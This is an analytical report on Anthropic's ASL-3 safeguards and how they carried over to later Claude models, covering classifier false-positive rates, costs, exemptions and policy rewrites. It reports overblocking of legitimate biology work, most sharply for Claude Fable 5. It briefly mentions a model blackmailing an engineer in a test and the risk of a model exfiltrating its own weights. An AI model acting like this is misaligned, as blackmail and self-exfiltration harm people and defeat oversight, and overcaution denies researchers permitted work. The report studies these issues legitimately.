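Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* still listed controls against weight theft among the company's ASL-3 protections. It also covered the newer possibility that a model might copy out its own weights and run unsupervised. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments treat the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one has yet used them to cause harm.

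Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of goals that the company last updated on 19 October, gives the clearest account of what remains to be done. In it, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic describes the items in the roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

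One of those goals concerns isolation. In May 2025 Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards keeping the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. A year later it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 2026 it had built a prototype to test how its main work would run in isolation. Most of the effort went into measuring how much this would reduce productivity, and less went into physical security to match. Anthropic plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

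Anthropic is building its own data centres, so it has also added goals for their physical security and for securing the machines in them. These data centres should reduce its dependence on cloud providers, but Anthropic will have to protect them itself. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

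Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for suspicious behaviour by employees and by the models. One stated purpose is to prevent theft. If the monitoring works, it would cover the employees whom the May 2025 amendment left out of the standard.

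## Costs to legitimate users

Protecting the model weights mostly burdens Anthropic's staff, who need a second person's approval to access them. The classifiers and monitoring also burden customers, some much more than others.

| Cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked requests | People who ask about advanced biology or chemistry, such as virologists and drug developers |
| Extra computing and delay | Anthropic, and all customers if it affects prices or speed |
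| Applying for an exemption | Organisations that do sensitive biology |
| Closer monitoring | All users to some degree, and exempt organisations the most |

Someone who uses Claude to write code or letters will hardly notice any of this. A virologist may face every cost in the table.

### How often the classifiers block harmless requests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said the new protections should cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a false-positive rate for the classifiers it launched that day. The available figures come from earlier and later systems, and they vary greatly depending on the test questions.

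| System | Date of publication or test | Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | January 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
| Improved version with the prototype's rules | January 2025 | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | January 2025 | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Chemical-weapons version | January 2025 | 1,000 chemistry chats | 3.4 points more than without it |
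| Chemical-weapons version | January 2025 | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Chemical-weapons version | January 2025 | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| Classifier before retraining | May 2025 | GPQA biology questions | 17.9% |
| The same classifier after retraining | May 2025 | GPQA biology questions | 21.5% |
| System with a linear probe | December 2025 | Live traffic, in a shadow deployment | 0.05% |

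MMLU contains school- and university-level exam questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The chemistry chats come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The 0.38-point increase that Sharma and colleagues measured is the best known of these figures, but it is a poor guide to Claude Opus 4. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system blocked more than four times as much. The scope of Claude Opus 4's classifiers was different from both, covering only biological weapons at launch.

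The later rate of 0.05%, from Cunningham and colleagues, is about 87% lower than 0.38%. The real improvement may be larger, because the newer system covered all four kinds of weapon and its rate counts every flag, including some that were presumably correct and others on requests Claude would have refused anyway. The 0.38-point figure counts only refusals that the classifiers added.

However, both figures are averages over all traffic. Among the chemistry chats, the classifiers' extra refusals were about nine times as common as in ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The classifiers also blocked more than one in four of the GPQA chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited capability in advanced science, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. This is a problem for specialists because Anthropic chose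 smaller classifiers for Claude Opus 4 to keep the system practical for everyone.

### Why a small average can hide a large problem

Suppose Claude has a million harmless conversations in a day, 5,000 of them about advanced biology, and the classifiers wrongly block 18% of those 5,000 and 0.02% of the rest. The 18% is roughly the rate in Anthropic's test before retraining, and the other numbers are invented.

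| Conversations | Number | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced biology | 5,000 | 900 | 18% |
| Everything else | 995,000 | 199 | 0.02% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 | 0.11% |

Anthropic's classifiers could block only about one in 900 harmless conversations overall and still block nearly one in five of a biologist's. Because a biologist asks many questions, the risk of a block also accumulates. If each question independently had an 18% chance of triggering the classifiers, the chance of asking ten without a block would be about 14%.

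The average block rate limits the share of a small group's conversations that can be blocked. At a rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would block 500 of a million conversations. If 5,000 of the million were about biology and every block fell on those, biologists would lose 10% of their conversations. If only 1,000 were about advanced biology, the limit for that group would be 50%. Readers therefore can't learn much about the effect on a group unless Anthropic also publishes the group's share of traffic or measures its block rate separately.

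A biologist's working day includes tasks unlike exam questions, such as writing emails and analysing data, so the 18% figure probably overstates how often the classifiers would interrupt a typical biologist. A virologist who works with dangerous pathogens might be interrupted more often.

### What a repair costs biologists

When Anthropic tested its method for repairing jailbreaks, retraining made the classifier much better at stopping new attacks. However, the share of harmless biology questions it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, an increase of one-fifth.

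This looks like a good trade for a single repair, but it would be a worse one if each new jailbreak led to a similar increase in false positives, because every repair would block more of biologists' harmless requests while most other users noticed nothing. Anthropic attributed the increase to more blocking of general biology content and expected that it could probably reverse it by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. The test shows how retraining can affect false positives, but it does not measure the false positive rate that Claude Opus 4 customers experienced.

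### Extra computing and delay

At launch, Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" without giving a number. Sharma and colleagues had estimated that the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers would add 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each classifier would have to process, and priced them at Anthropic's public rates. The average prompt, including any accompanying text, was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing what users had sent.

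Cunningham and colleagues report that the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, cost about 50% more to run than the system it replaced. Splitting the screening into two stages, along with newer models and other efficiencies, then cut that cost by a factor of 5.4. Adding the probe brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40.

These figures roughly fit Anthropic's later estimate of about 1% extra compute. If the older system added about 24%, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. The calculation is approximate because the guarded model differed between tests.

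Anthropic pays for the extra computing, which affects customers only if it leads to higher prices or tighter usage limits. A 1% increase is small, though an increase of nearly a quarter would have been hard to ignore at Anthropic's scale.

Extra computing does not necessarily mean a longer wait, since the output classifier works while Claude is still writing. There appears to be no published measurement of the delay. For most people, the delay is probably much less of a nuisance than a wrongly blocked answer, which leaves them to rephrase the question, switch models or give up.

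### How trusted-user exemptions work

Anthropic lets some customers use Claude Opus 4 without the real-time classifiers if their legitimate business needs require it. Its staff vet each applicant by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information.

Anyone who stole an exempt customer's credentials would not need a jailbreak. The Responsible Scaling Policy therefore allows exemptions only if other controls, such as secure access, monitoring, record-keeping and plans for handling incidents, give equivalent assurance. Exempt customers are blocked less often, but they have to meet security requirements and accept Anthropic's continued monitoring of their use of the model.

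A large drug company can manage this easily, since it has lawyers, security staff and probably an account manager at Anthropic. The process suits other people less well:

- students and independent researchers, who have no organisation for Anthropic to vet;
- small laboratories and new companies without formal security practices;
- scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude;
- doctors, teachers and journalists who need one answer today and would not apply for an exemption to get it.

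Anthropic does not appear to have published how many organisations apply for exemptions, how many it accepts or how long a decision takes. Without those numbers, it is hard to know how much the exemptions reduce the burden on biologists. Anthropic also relied on exemptions when it argued that few people have a motive to look for jailbreaks, but that argument holds only for people with a realistic chance of getting an exemption.

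By 2026 Anthropic had turned the exemptions into a formal scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. In September 2026 the AI vendor IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only in *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. On the product page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life sciences researchers to apply, which suggests that the programme has become easier to enter, but it still describes access to that model as limited to vetted organisations.

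### Closer monitoring

All users give up some privacy because automated systems analyse their conversations for signs of misuse, and most will never know this happened. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic also "offboards" people who persistently try to jailbreak Claude. An honest researcher who keeps rephrasing a blocked question could look somewhat like one of them.

Scientists in sensitive fields face a greater risk because their ordinary work can look like preparation for a weapon. However, the scientists whose cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had broken its regional rules, so their cases do not show that Anthropic closes the accounts of biologists who follow the rules.

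Monitoring also requires Anthropic to keep records, which may worry a drug developer whose unpublished compounds are its most valuable secret. Customers seem to have objected, since Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (2026) lists data retention, price and safeguards among the subjects of feedback the new model was meant to address.

### What users of Claude Opus 4 and its successors reported

First-hand complaints about Claude Opus 4's biology filters are scarce. The clearest user account is pell's report of a flagged vaccine question, but it dates from May 2026 and concerns a much later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

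The lack of complaints fits Anthropic's claim that the classifiers affected very few people, but it doesn't show that the classifiers were accurate in biology. Virologists are a tiny share of Claude's users, and a researcher whose question is blocked may try another company's model instead of complaining. One forum complaint doesn't show how often the classifiers blocked legitimate questions, but it does show that they could block the kind of medical research Anthropic wants to support.

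### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with far broader restrictions, drew much more criticism. Anthropic "intentionally launched" it with almost all biology queries blocked. Users usually still got an answer, because blocked queries fell back to a less capable Opus model.

Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. For anyone who worked in biology, this happened frequently. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers, which was especially awkward because Anthropic was promoting the model as a tool for drug discovery.

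*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's overblocking became a running joke. One observer quipped that it "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Fallbacks to a weaker model also create a problem for scientists, because different models may have produced different parts of the same analysis. IntuitionLabs therefore advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. This takes extra work even when the weaker model's answer is good.

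Anthropic defended the broad filter as the quickest way to release the model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. This choice burdened biologists most and mainly benefited users in other fields. Biologists were not necessarily worse off than under a delay, because they could still use the older models, and Fable 5 for other work.

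In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company said users should see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

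The 85% figure is a reduction in the number of fallbacks, and Anthropic did not publish the rate before or after the update. The total could have fallen by that much without any improvement for specialists. For example, if 90 of every 100 fallbacks came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research, the update could have removed 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the research ones. Anthropic wrote that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

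### A biologist's case against the restrictions

An anonymous biologist made the broadest argument against such limits in a June 2026 guest post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. Fable 5 was offline at the time because of a US export-control directive. The biologist worried less about the inconvenience of one model than about governments making its restrictions mandatory. If every new model had to follow Fable 5's original rules, people could not ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework.

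The author's central argument is that all technology has harmful uses, so whoever wants to restrict a technology must show that its dangers are unusually large compared with its benefits. The author sees no well-founded evidence that frontier models make mass murder easier than other technologies do, and argues that Anthropic's public claims about biological risk go well beyond the competence in biology it has shown. As a warning, the author points out that the United States once controlled cryptography as a munition.

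Anthropic's safety policy puts the burden on showing that a model is safe. Disagreement over this approach comes down to whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one. Restricting a harmless model slows down many researchers, perhaps including some who would have found new treatments, while releasing a dangerous one could contribute to a pandemic. Someone who thinks that a model is extremely unlikely to contribute to a pandemic can reasonably object to slowing down research every day to prevent it.

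The author also argues that intelligence alone cannot speed up biology much, because researchers have to learn how living systems behave through slow experiments. This is a fair reason to doubt that a chatbot could enable a beginner to build a weapon, and the 2025 laboratory trial partly supports it. But the argument is in tension with the author's other claim, that AI could greatly accelerate the search for new therapies. If experiments are the main bottleneck in both cases, restricting the models prevents less harm but also sacrifices less medical progress.

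Another objection is that Chinese models would catch up in under a year, so regulation would only delay access. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's voluntary limits. One of the September 2026 cases supports it, since a platform that Anthropic had banned sent its biology questions to other companies' models. A delay can still be useful if it gives governments and laboratories time to improve their defences, but it also makes honest researchers wait.

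Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the post directly, but its August explanation addresses some of the same points. Anthropic accepted that its filters frustrated legitimate users and that dangerous and beneficial research can look identical. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Unlike the post, Anthropic concluded from this overlap that it should block some legitimate research and offer researchers separate, trusted access.

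The August update resolved the complaint about health questions and coursework, at least in Anthropic's own tests. To accommodate drug developers and virologists, Anthropic relies almost entirely on its programmes for trusted users.

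## How ASL-3 became the baseline for later Claude models

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the weapons threshold. It does not appear to have ever announced such a conclusion. It gave the same protections, or ones it considers at least as strong, to every later model except Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025.

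Since February 2026 Anthropic has used two new thresholds. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. The Mythos models in the table are available only to selected customers, and each numbered Fable model is a Mythos model with extra safeguards for general release.

| Released | Model | Protections | Anthropic's position on weapons risk |
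|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Could not rule out significant help |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Chose the level in light of its tests |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Only limited risks |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | Did not cross the next threshold, though this was hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | Below the next threshold |
| February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | At or below Opus 4.6 in automated tests |
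| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Needs safeguards against CB-1 risks |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Could save even experts time; below CB-2 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same as Opus 5 | Handled as a CB-1 model |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | CB-1 safeguards, expanded for biology | Handled as CB-1 models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | CB-1 safeguards | Thought capable of significant help |
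| July 2026 | Opus 5 | ASL-3 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 | ASL-3, expanded for biology | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | ASL-3, expanded for biology | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Same as Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Same as Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |

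Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but as of its 2 October 2026 update, it had no entry for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model.

### The question about Claude Opus 4 stayed open

Anthropic seems never to have settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In September 2025, more than three months after the release, it still called the decision precautionary and wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" the risk. At that point, only the Claude Opus 4 family had the classifiers.

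In February 2026 Anthropic reported that some models had clearly approached the thresholds in its policy, but that it was still very unsure whether they had passed them. In its July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes our threshold" for basic weapons help. It could hardly say with full confidence, then, that the much weaker Claude Opus 4 passed. It could still have concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but there is no sign that it did. Anthropic later judged that Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous research, which suggests the model was below the threshold, but the threshold is about people without those skills.

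Anthropic said its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial that could have helped, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

Anthropic also had little reason to keep investigating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. By the end of 2025 it was applying them to newer Opus and Sonnet models, so finding that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them would have changed the treatment of only one ageing model. Anthropic had also found that it could run the protections at "reasonable costs", so it had much less motive to settle the question than if they had been very expensive.

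### From "cannot rule out" to "treat as"

Anthropic's wording on whether its models significantly help would-be weapon-makers who have basic training became firmer until June 2026 and then more cautious again. Anthropic did not begin to claim that they do on any single date.

Anthropic's wording first changed with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when it wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". This sounds more definite than saying that it could not rule something out. But Anthropic's conclusions about weapons concerned the higher threshold, CBRN-4, and it did not say that the model had crossed the lower one.

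In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 could provide relevant information that "could save even experts substantial time", though saving experts time is different from enabling beginners.

Anthropic made its firmest statements in June 2026. It thought Claude Sonnet 5 was "capable of significantly helping" people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons. It also wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves". A reader could fairly take either statement as a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

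In July, a month later, Anthropic again described its decision as a precaution. It wrote that Claude Opus 5 was broadly more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as able to give significant help. It would therefore treat Opus 5 the same way. It used nearly the same reasoning for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Nothing Anthropic reported suggests that its models had become less dangerous since June. The July wording is probably the better guide to Anthropic's view, because it addresses the uncertainty directly and fits the ambiguous laboratory results.

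Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it treated earlier models that way, and those decisions go back to what it could not rule out in 2025. Saying that Anthropic found the model had reached CB-1 is therefore a slight overstatement. Comparing each model with its predecessors is safer here than it was for Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic was wrong about Claude Sonnet 3.7, it may have given Claude Sonnet 4 too little protection, whereas if it was too cautious about the early ASL-3 models, it has given later models more protection than they needed.

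### The smaller models

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model released after May 2025 that Anthropic placed under ASL-2. CMSWire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Haiku 4.5*, which reproduces the company's announcement, attributes this to safety testing that showed "only limited risks" in the production of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* also bases the level on test results.

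The mid-sized Sonnet models had already moved to ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 in May 2025, but four months later Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The small Haiku models followed in October 2026 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Because that model was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess its weapons-related abilities. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Claude Opus 5.

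This is much less evidence than Anthropic collected for Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested with expert red-teaming and a planning trial with human participants. The difference is reasonable because a company does not need much evidence to apply safeguards it has already built, though automated tests are a poor basis for declaring a capable model safe.

Anthropic handled Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly. It ran a preliminary assessment and found that the model performed at or below the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 protections. That is a good reason to think Sonnet 4.6 needed no more protection than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that it needed as much. Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the CB-1 safeguards, though it acknowledged that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Since Haiku 4.5, Anthropic has not cleared any new model for ASL-2.

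The older exceptions to the ASL-3 baseline, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, still matter as long as people can use them, as the bird flu case of September 2026 showed.

### What the 2026 policy kept of ASL-3

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

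In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It included ASL-3 in its own plans, which it says it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When ASL-3 applies | Unless Anthropic shows the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | When a model has the CB-1 ability |
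| Protection against misuse | Robust to persistent attempts, judged by seven criteria | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, with access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence |
| Protection against theft | Strong protection against listed groups of attackers | "A number of noteworthy security controls" |
| Later changes | Safeguards must meet the written standard | Details may change, but protections must stay equally or more robust |

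Anthropic's commitment to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections kept the main parts of the system it launched in 2025. The policy links the words "ASL-3 protections" to the May 2025 announcement. Anthropic had called the protections provisional when it applied them to Claude Opus 4, but they became the minimum against which it would judge future models.

That minimum is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic promised classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but it never published a single measure of how well the launch version withstood new attacks by people. The initial classifiers also covered only biological weapons, but the new threshold includes chemical weapons. Read literally, the promise does not specify how much chemistry later classifiers must cover.

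The promise about theft changed most. Critics could compare version 2.2's list of attackers with Anthropic's defences, as Habryka did when he argued that the company was not protected against its cloud providers. The phrase "noteworthy security controls" gives them much less to test. For the industry at this threshold, Anthropic also recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", which resembles the old ASL-2 security standard. This fits Karnofsky's argument that stopping most opportunistic attackers is enough at this level of capability.

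The new policy is also less clear about what happens if the protections fall short. The earlier policy required interim measures and, if those failed, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports explaining how it decided whether to continue given the risks. It commits to delaying a model in only two cases, both of which depend on its position relative to competitors and concern models far more capable than the CB-1 threshold requires. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can also choose to pause in other circumstances.

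Anthropic kept ASL-3's classifiers, bounty programme and controls on trusted users in the rewrite, and has since extended them to more models. But the rewrite weakened the requirement to respond when a safeguard fails. Anthropic also promised to maintain the protections, unaware that the classifiers were not running for many of its contractors at the time.

Anthropic has changed the policy four more times since then. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest, and it keeps version 3.0's plan for ASL-3. Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections on existing models, but no longer uses them to set out protections for future capabilities, because it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for that purpose.

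### How CB-1 and CB-2 relate to the old thresholds

CB-1 is close to CBRN-3, the threshold at issue with Claude Opus 4. Both concern significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. But CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and adds a requirement that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

CB-2 differs much more from CBRN-4, the old threshold that covered help to state weapons programmes and would have triggered ASL-4. By November 2025, Anthropic was struggling to rule CBRN-4 out. In a trial, experts using Claude Opus 4.5 produced much better protocols than with earlier models, though critical errors still made them unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "less clear" than it would like.

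Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic understood the threshold as raising a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one, and had limited knowledge of what such programmes could already do because access to information was restricted. Anthropic still placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold in February 2026. In one virology trial, people using that model made fewer critical mistakes than those working alone but did not fully succeed.

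The situation was becoming similar to that of May 2025, but one level higher. If Anthropic had no longer been able to rule out CBRN-4, its old policy would have required safeguards that the policy left largely undefined. When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It restructured the policy before reaching those levels.

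Anthropic then defined CB-2 twice in three months.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps threat actors | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible harm | Far beyond catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

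The May version lowered the level of harm required to cross the threshold but raised the level of ability. A model must now let a team design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". The new version is easier to apply because it depends on whether a model can do a specific expert's job. But it took effect shortly before the release of Claude Mythos 5, and it could miss a model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing a specialist.

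In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1 in tests related to novel weapons and did not cross CB-2. Expert red-teamers found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on paper abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice.

These are good reasons to think that Claude Opus 5.5 could not replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it could not significantly help a team of experts, who could correct its mistakes and supply their own ideas. Anthropic had already said it was uncertain how much Claude Sonnet 5 might speed up people with the relevant expertise. Under the February definition, Anthropic would probably have found CB-2 harder to rule out.

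Crossing CB-2 would also have milder consequences than the old policy suggested. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and share policy recommendations with governments. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter and would probably require security close to RAND's fourth level, which is above ASL-3. ASL-3 is therefore the minimum for Anthropic's own protections at both thresholds, which differ mainly in how much biology and chemistry the protections cover.

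### What still separates the models

The ASL-3 label is now a very weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. In May 2025 it distinguished a model that might give beginners significant help from one that Anthropic had cleared of that risk. By October 2026 Anthropic was applying protections of this kind to everything from Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model, to Claude Mythos 5.1. Customers can still infer from the label that classifiers screen for weapons content, unless they have an exemption.

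Later Claude models differ in whether they have what Anthropic calls expanded biology safeguards, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic applies them to Claude Opus 5.5 and the recent Fable models, but not to Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. It has not concluded that any of these models crosses CB-2, so the expanded safeguards are a precaution, as ASL-3 was for Claude Opus 4.

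Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now differ much as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. They scored 169.12 and 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability and had similar results on three automated tests related to CB-1. But Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 at work relevant to novel weapons, partly because Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. It therefore gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards, even though both models count as CB-1.

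Customers cannot tell from a Claude model's safety level alone what it will do for a biologist. They also have to check its classifiers and access rules. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model and the same official safety level, but vetted customers use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this.

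## Caution, marketing or an easy call

Observers have disagreed since launch day about why Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, which it has kept for more than a year. It may have accepted real drawbacks to guard against a danger it could not prove. It may have seen that a warning about biological weapons would advertise its model. Or the safeguards may have been so narrow and well prepared that the decision was easy.

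The early response among people who follow AI safety was mostly favourable. Three days after the release, thezvi wrote that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, did some of the research into its models' bad behaviour and then reacted "reasonably" by imposing ASL-3. According to The Stack, more headlines went to a different finding, that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Anthropic's openness also drew hostility. thezvi complained that others had presented such findings out of context, as if they were common behaviours that Anthropic had engineered and endorsed, though similar things happen with other companies' models.

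### The case for caution

On the day of the launch, Kaplan made the main argument for caution. He told Perrigo the danger was that a novice terrorist like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh might make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. If Anthropic was unsure it could rule this out, Kaplan said, "we want to bias towards caution". He added that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, but COVID had killed millions.

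This is an argument about expected harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing the model under ASL-2 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed a million people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and safeguards that halved the chance would save 500 on average, even though they would almost certainly turn out to have been unnecessary. The argument depends heavily on the chance of such an attack, and nobody had a reliable estimate of it. If it were one in a billion, the same safeguards would save an average of 0.0005 lives and might not justify the inconvenience to biologists.

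Some outsiders took the warning at face value. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, published by Lawfare a week after the release, Adler (2025) treated Claude 4 as a sign that AI able to help build biological weapons was coming and could soon be widely available.

### A warning that sells the product

The Stack made the clearest contemporary suggestion that Anthropic had a commercial motive. After judging that the risks remained low, it wrote that a cynic could be forgiven for wondering about "the potential marketing utility of such warnings", since more than 1,700 models were competing for attention. It made the remark in passing and gave no evidence about Anthropic's motives.

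The marketing argument is stronger when made in full. By warning that its model may be dangerously good at biology, a company also tells drug developers that the model is good at biology. Strict security may also appeal to banks and governments. Anthropic planned some of the publicity, since Kaplan gave TIME an interview before the release. TIME briefly published its article before Anthropic announced the model, then took it down and restored it later that morning.

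Safety warnings could also lead to rules that suit the company giving them. Anthropic said it hoped its policy would set an industry standard and perhaps inform regulators. A law modelled on ASL-3 would cost Anthropic little because it had already built the safeguards, while a new competitor would have to build them from scratch.

The best-known accusations of this kind are about later models, so they aren't evidence of what Anthropic intended in May 2025. In 2026 Entrepreneur reported that critics including David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which normally means shaping regulation to a company's own advantage. They were responding to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the general public. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist in June 2026, accused the company of "fear-mongering",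 but it was about Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's general approach to biology.

The biologist's account also makes it harder to believe that such warnings reliably benefit Anthropic. The biologist argued that Anthropic had partly brought the US export-control directive against Fable 5 on itself by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons and calling for regulation. Anthropic could still have hoped that its warnings would bring favourable rules, but the account shows that such a strategy would be risky.

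### Why the decision may have been easy

Nobody prominent appears to have made a full case that the May 2025 decision was easy. Most of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic.

Kaplan told Perrigo that the safeguards were meant to block only biological weapons that could cause something like a pandemic, not every one that might kill people. Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance and expected only moderate computing costs. The stronger security protected the model weights, which any AI company would want to keep from competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ASL-3 "did prove feasible".

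Anthropic also had little left to decide by launch day. Its policy did not allow a release under ASL-2 and the new safeguards were ready, so the realistic alternative to launching with them was to hold back its best model.

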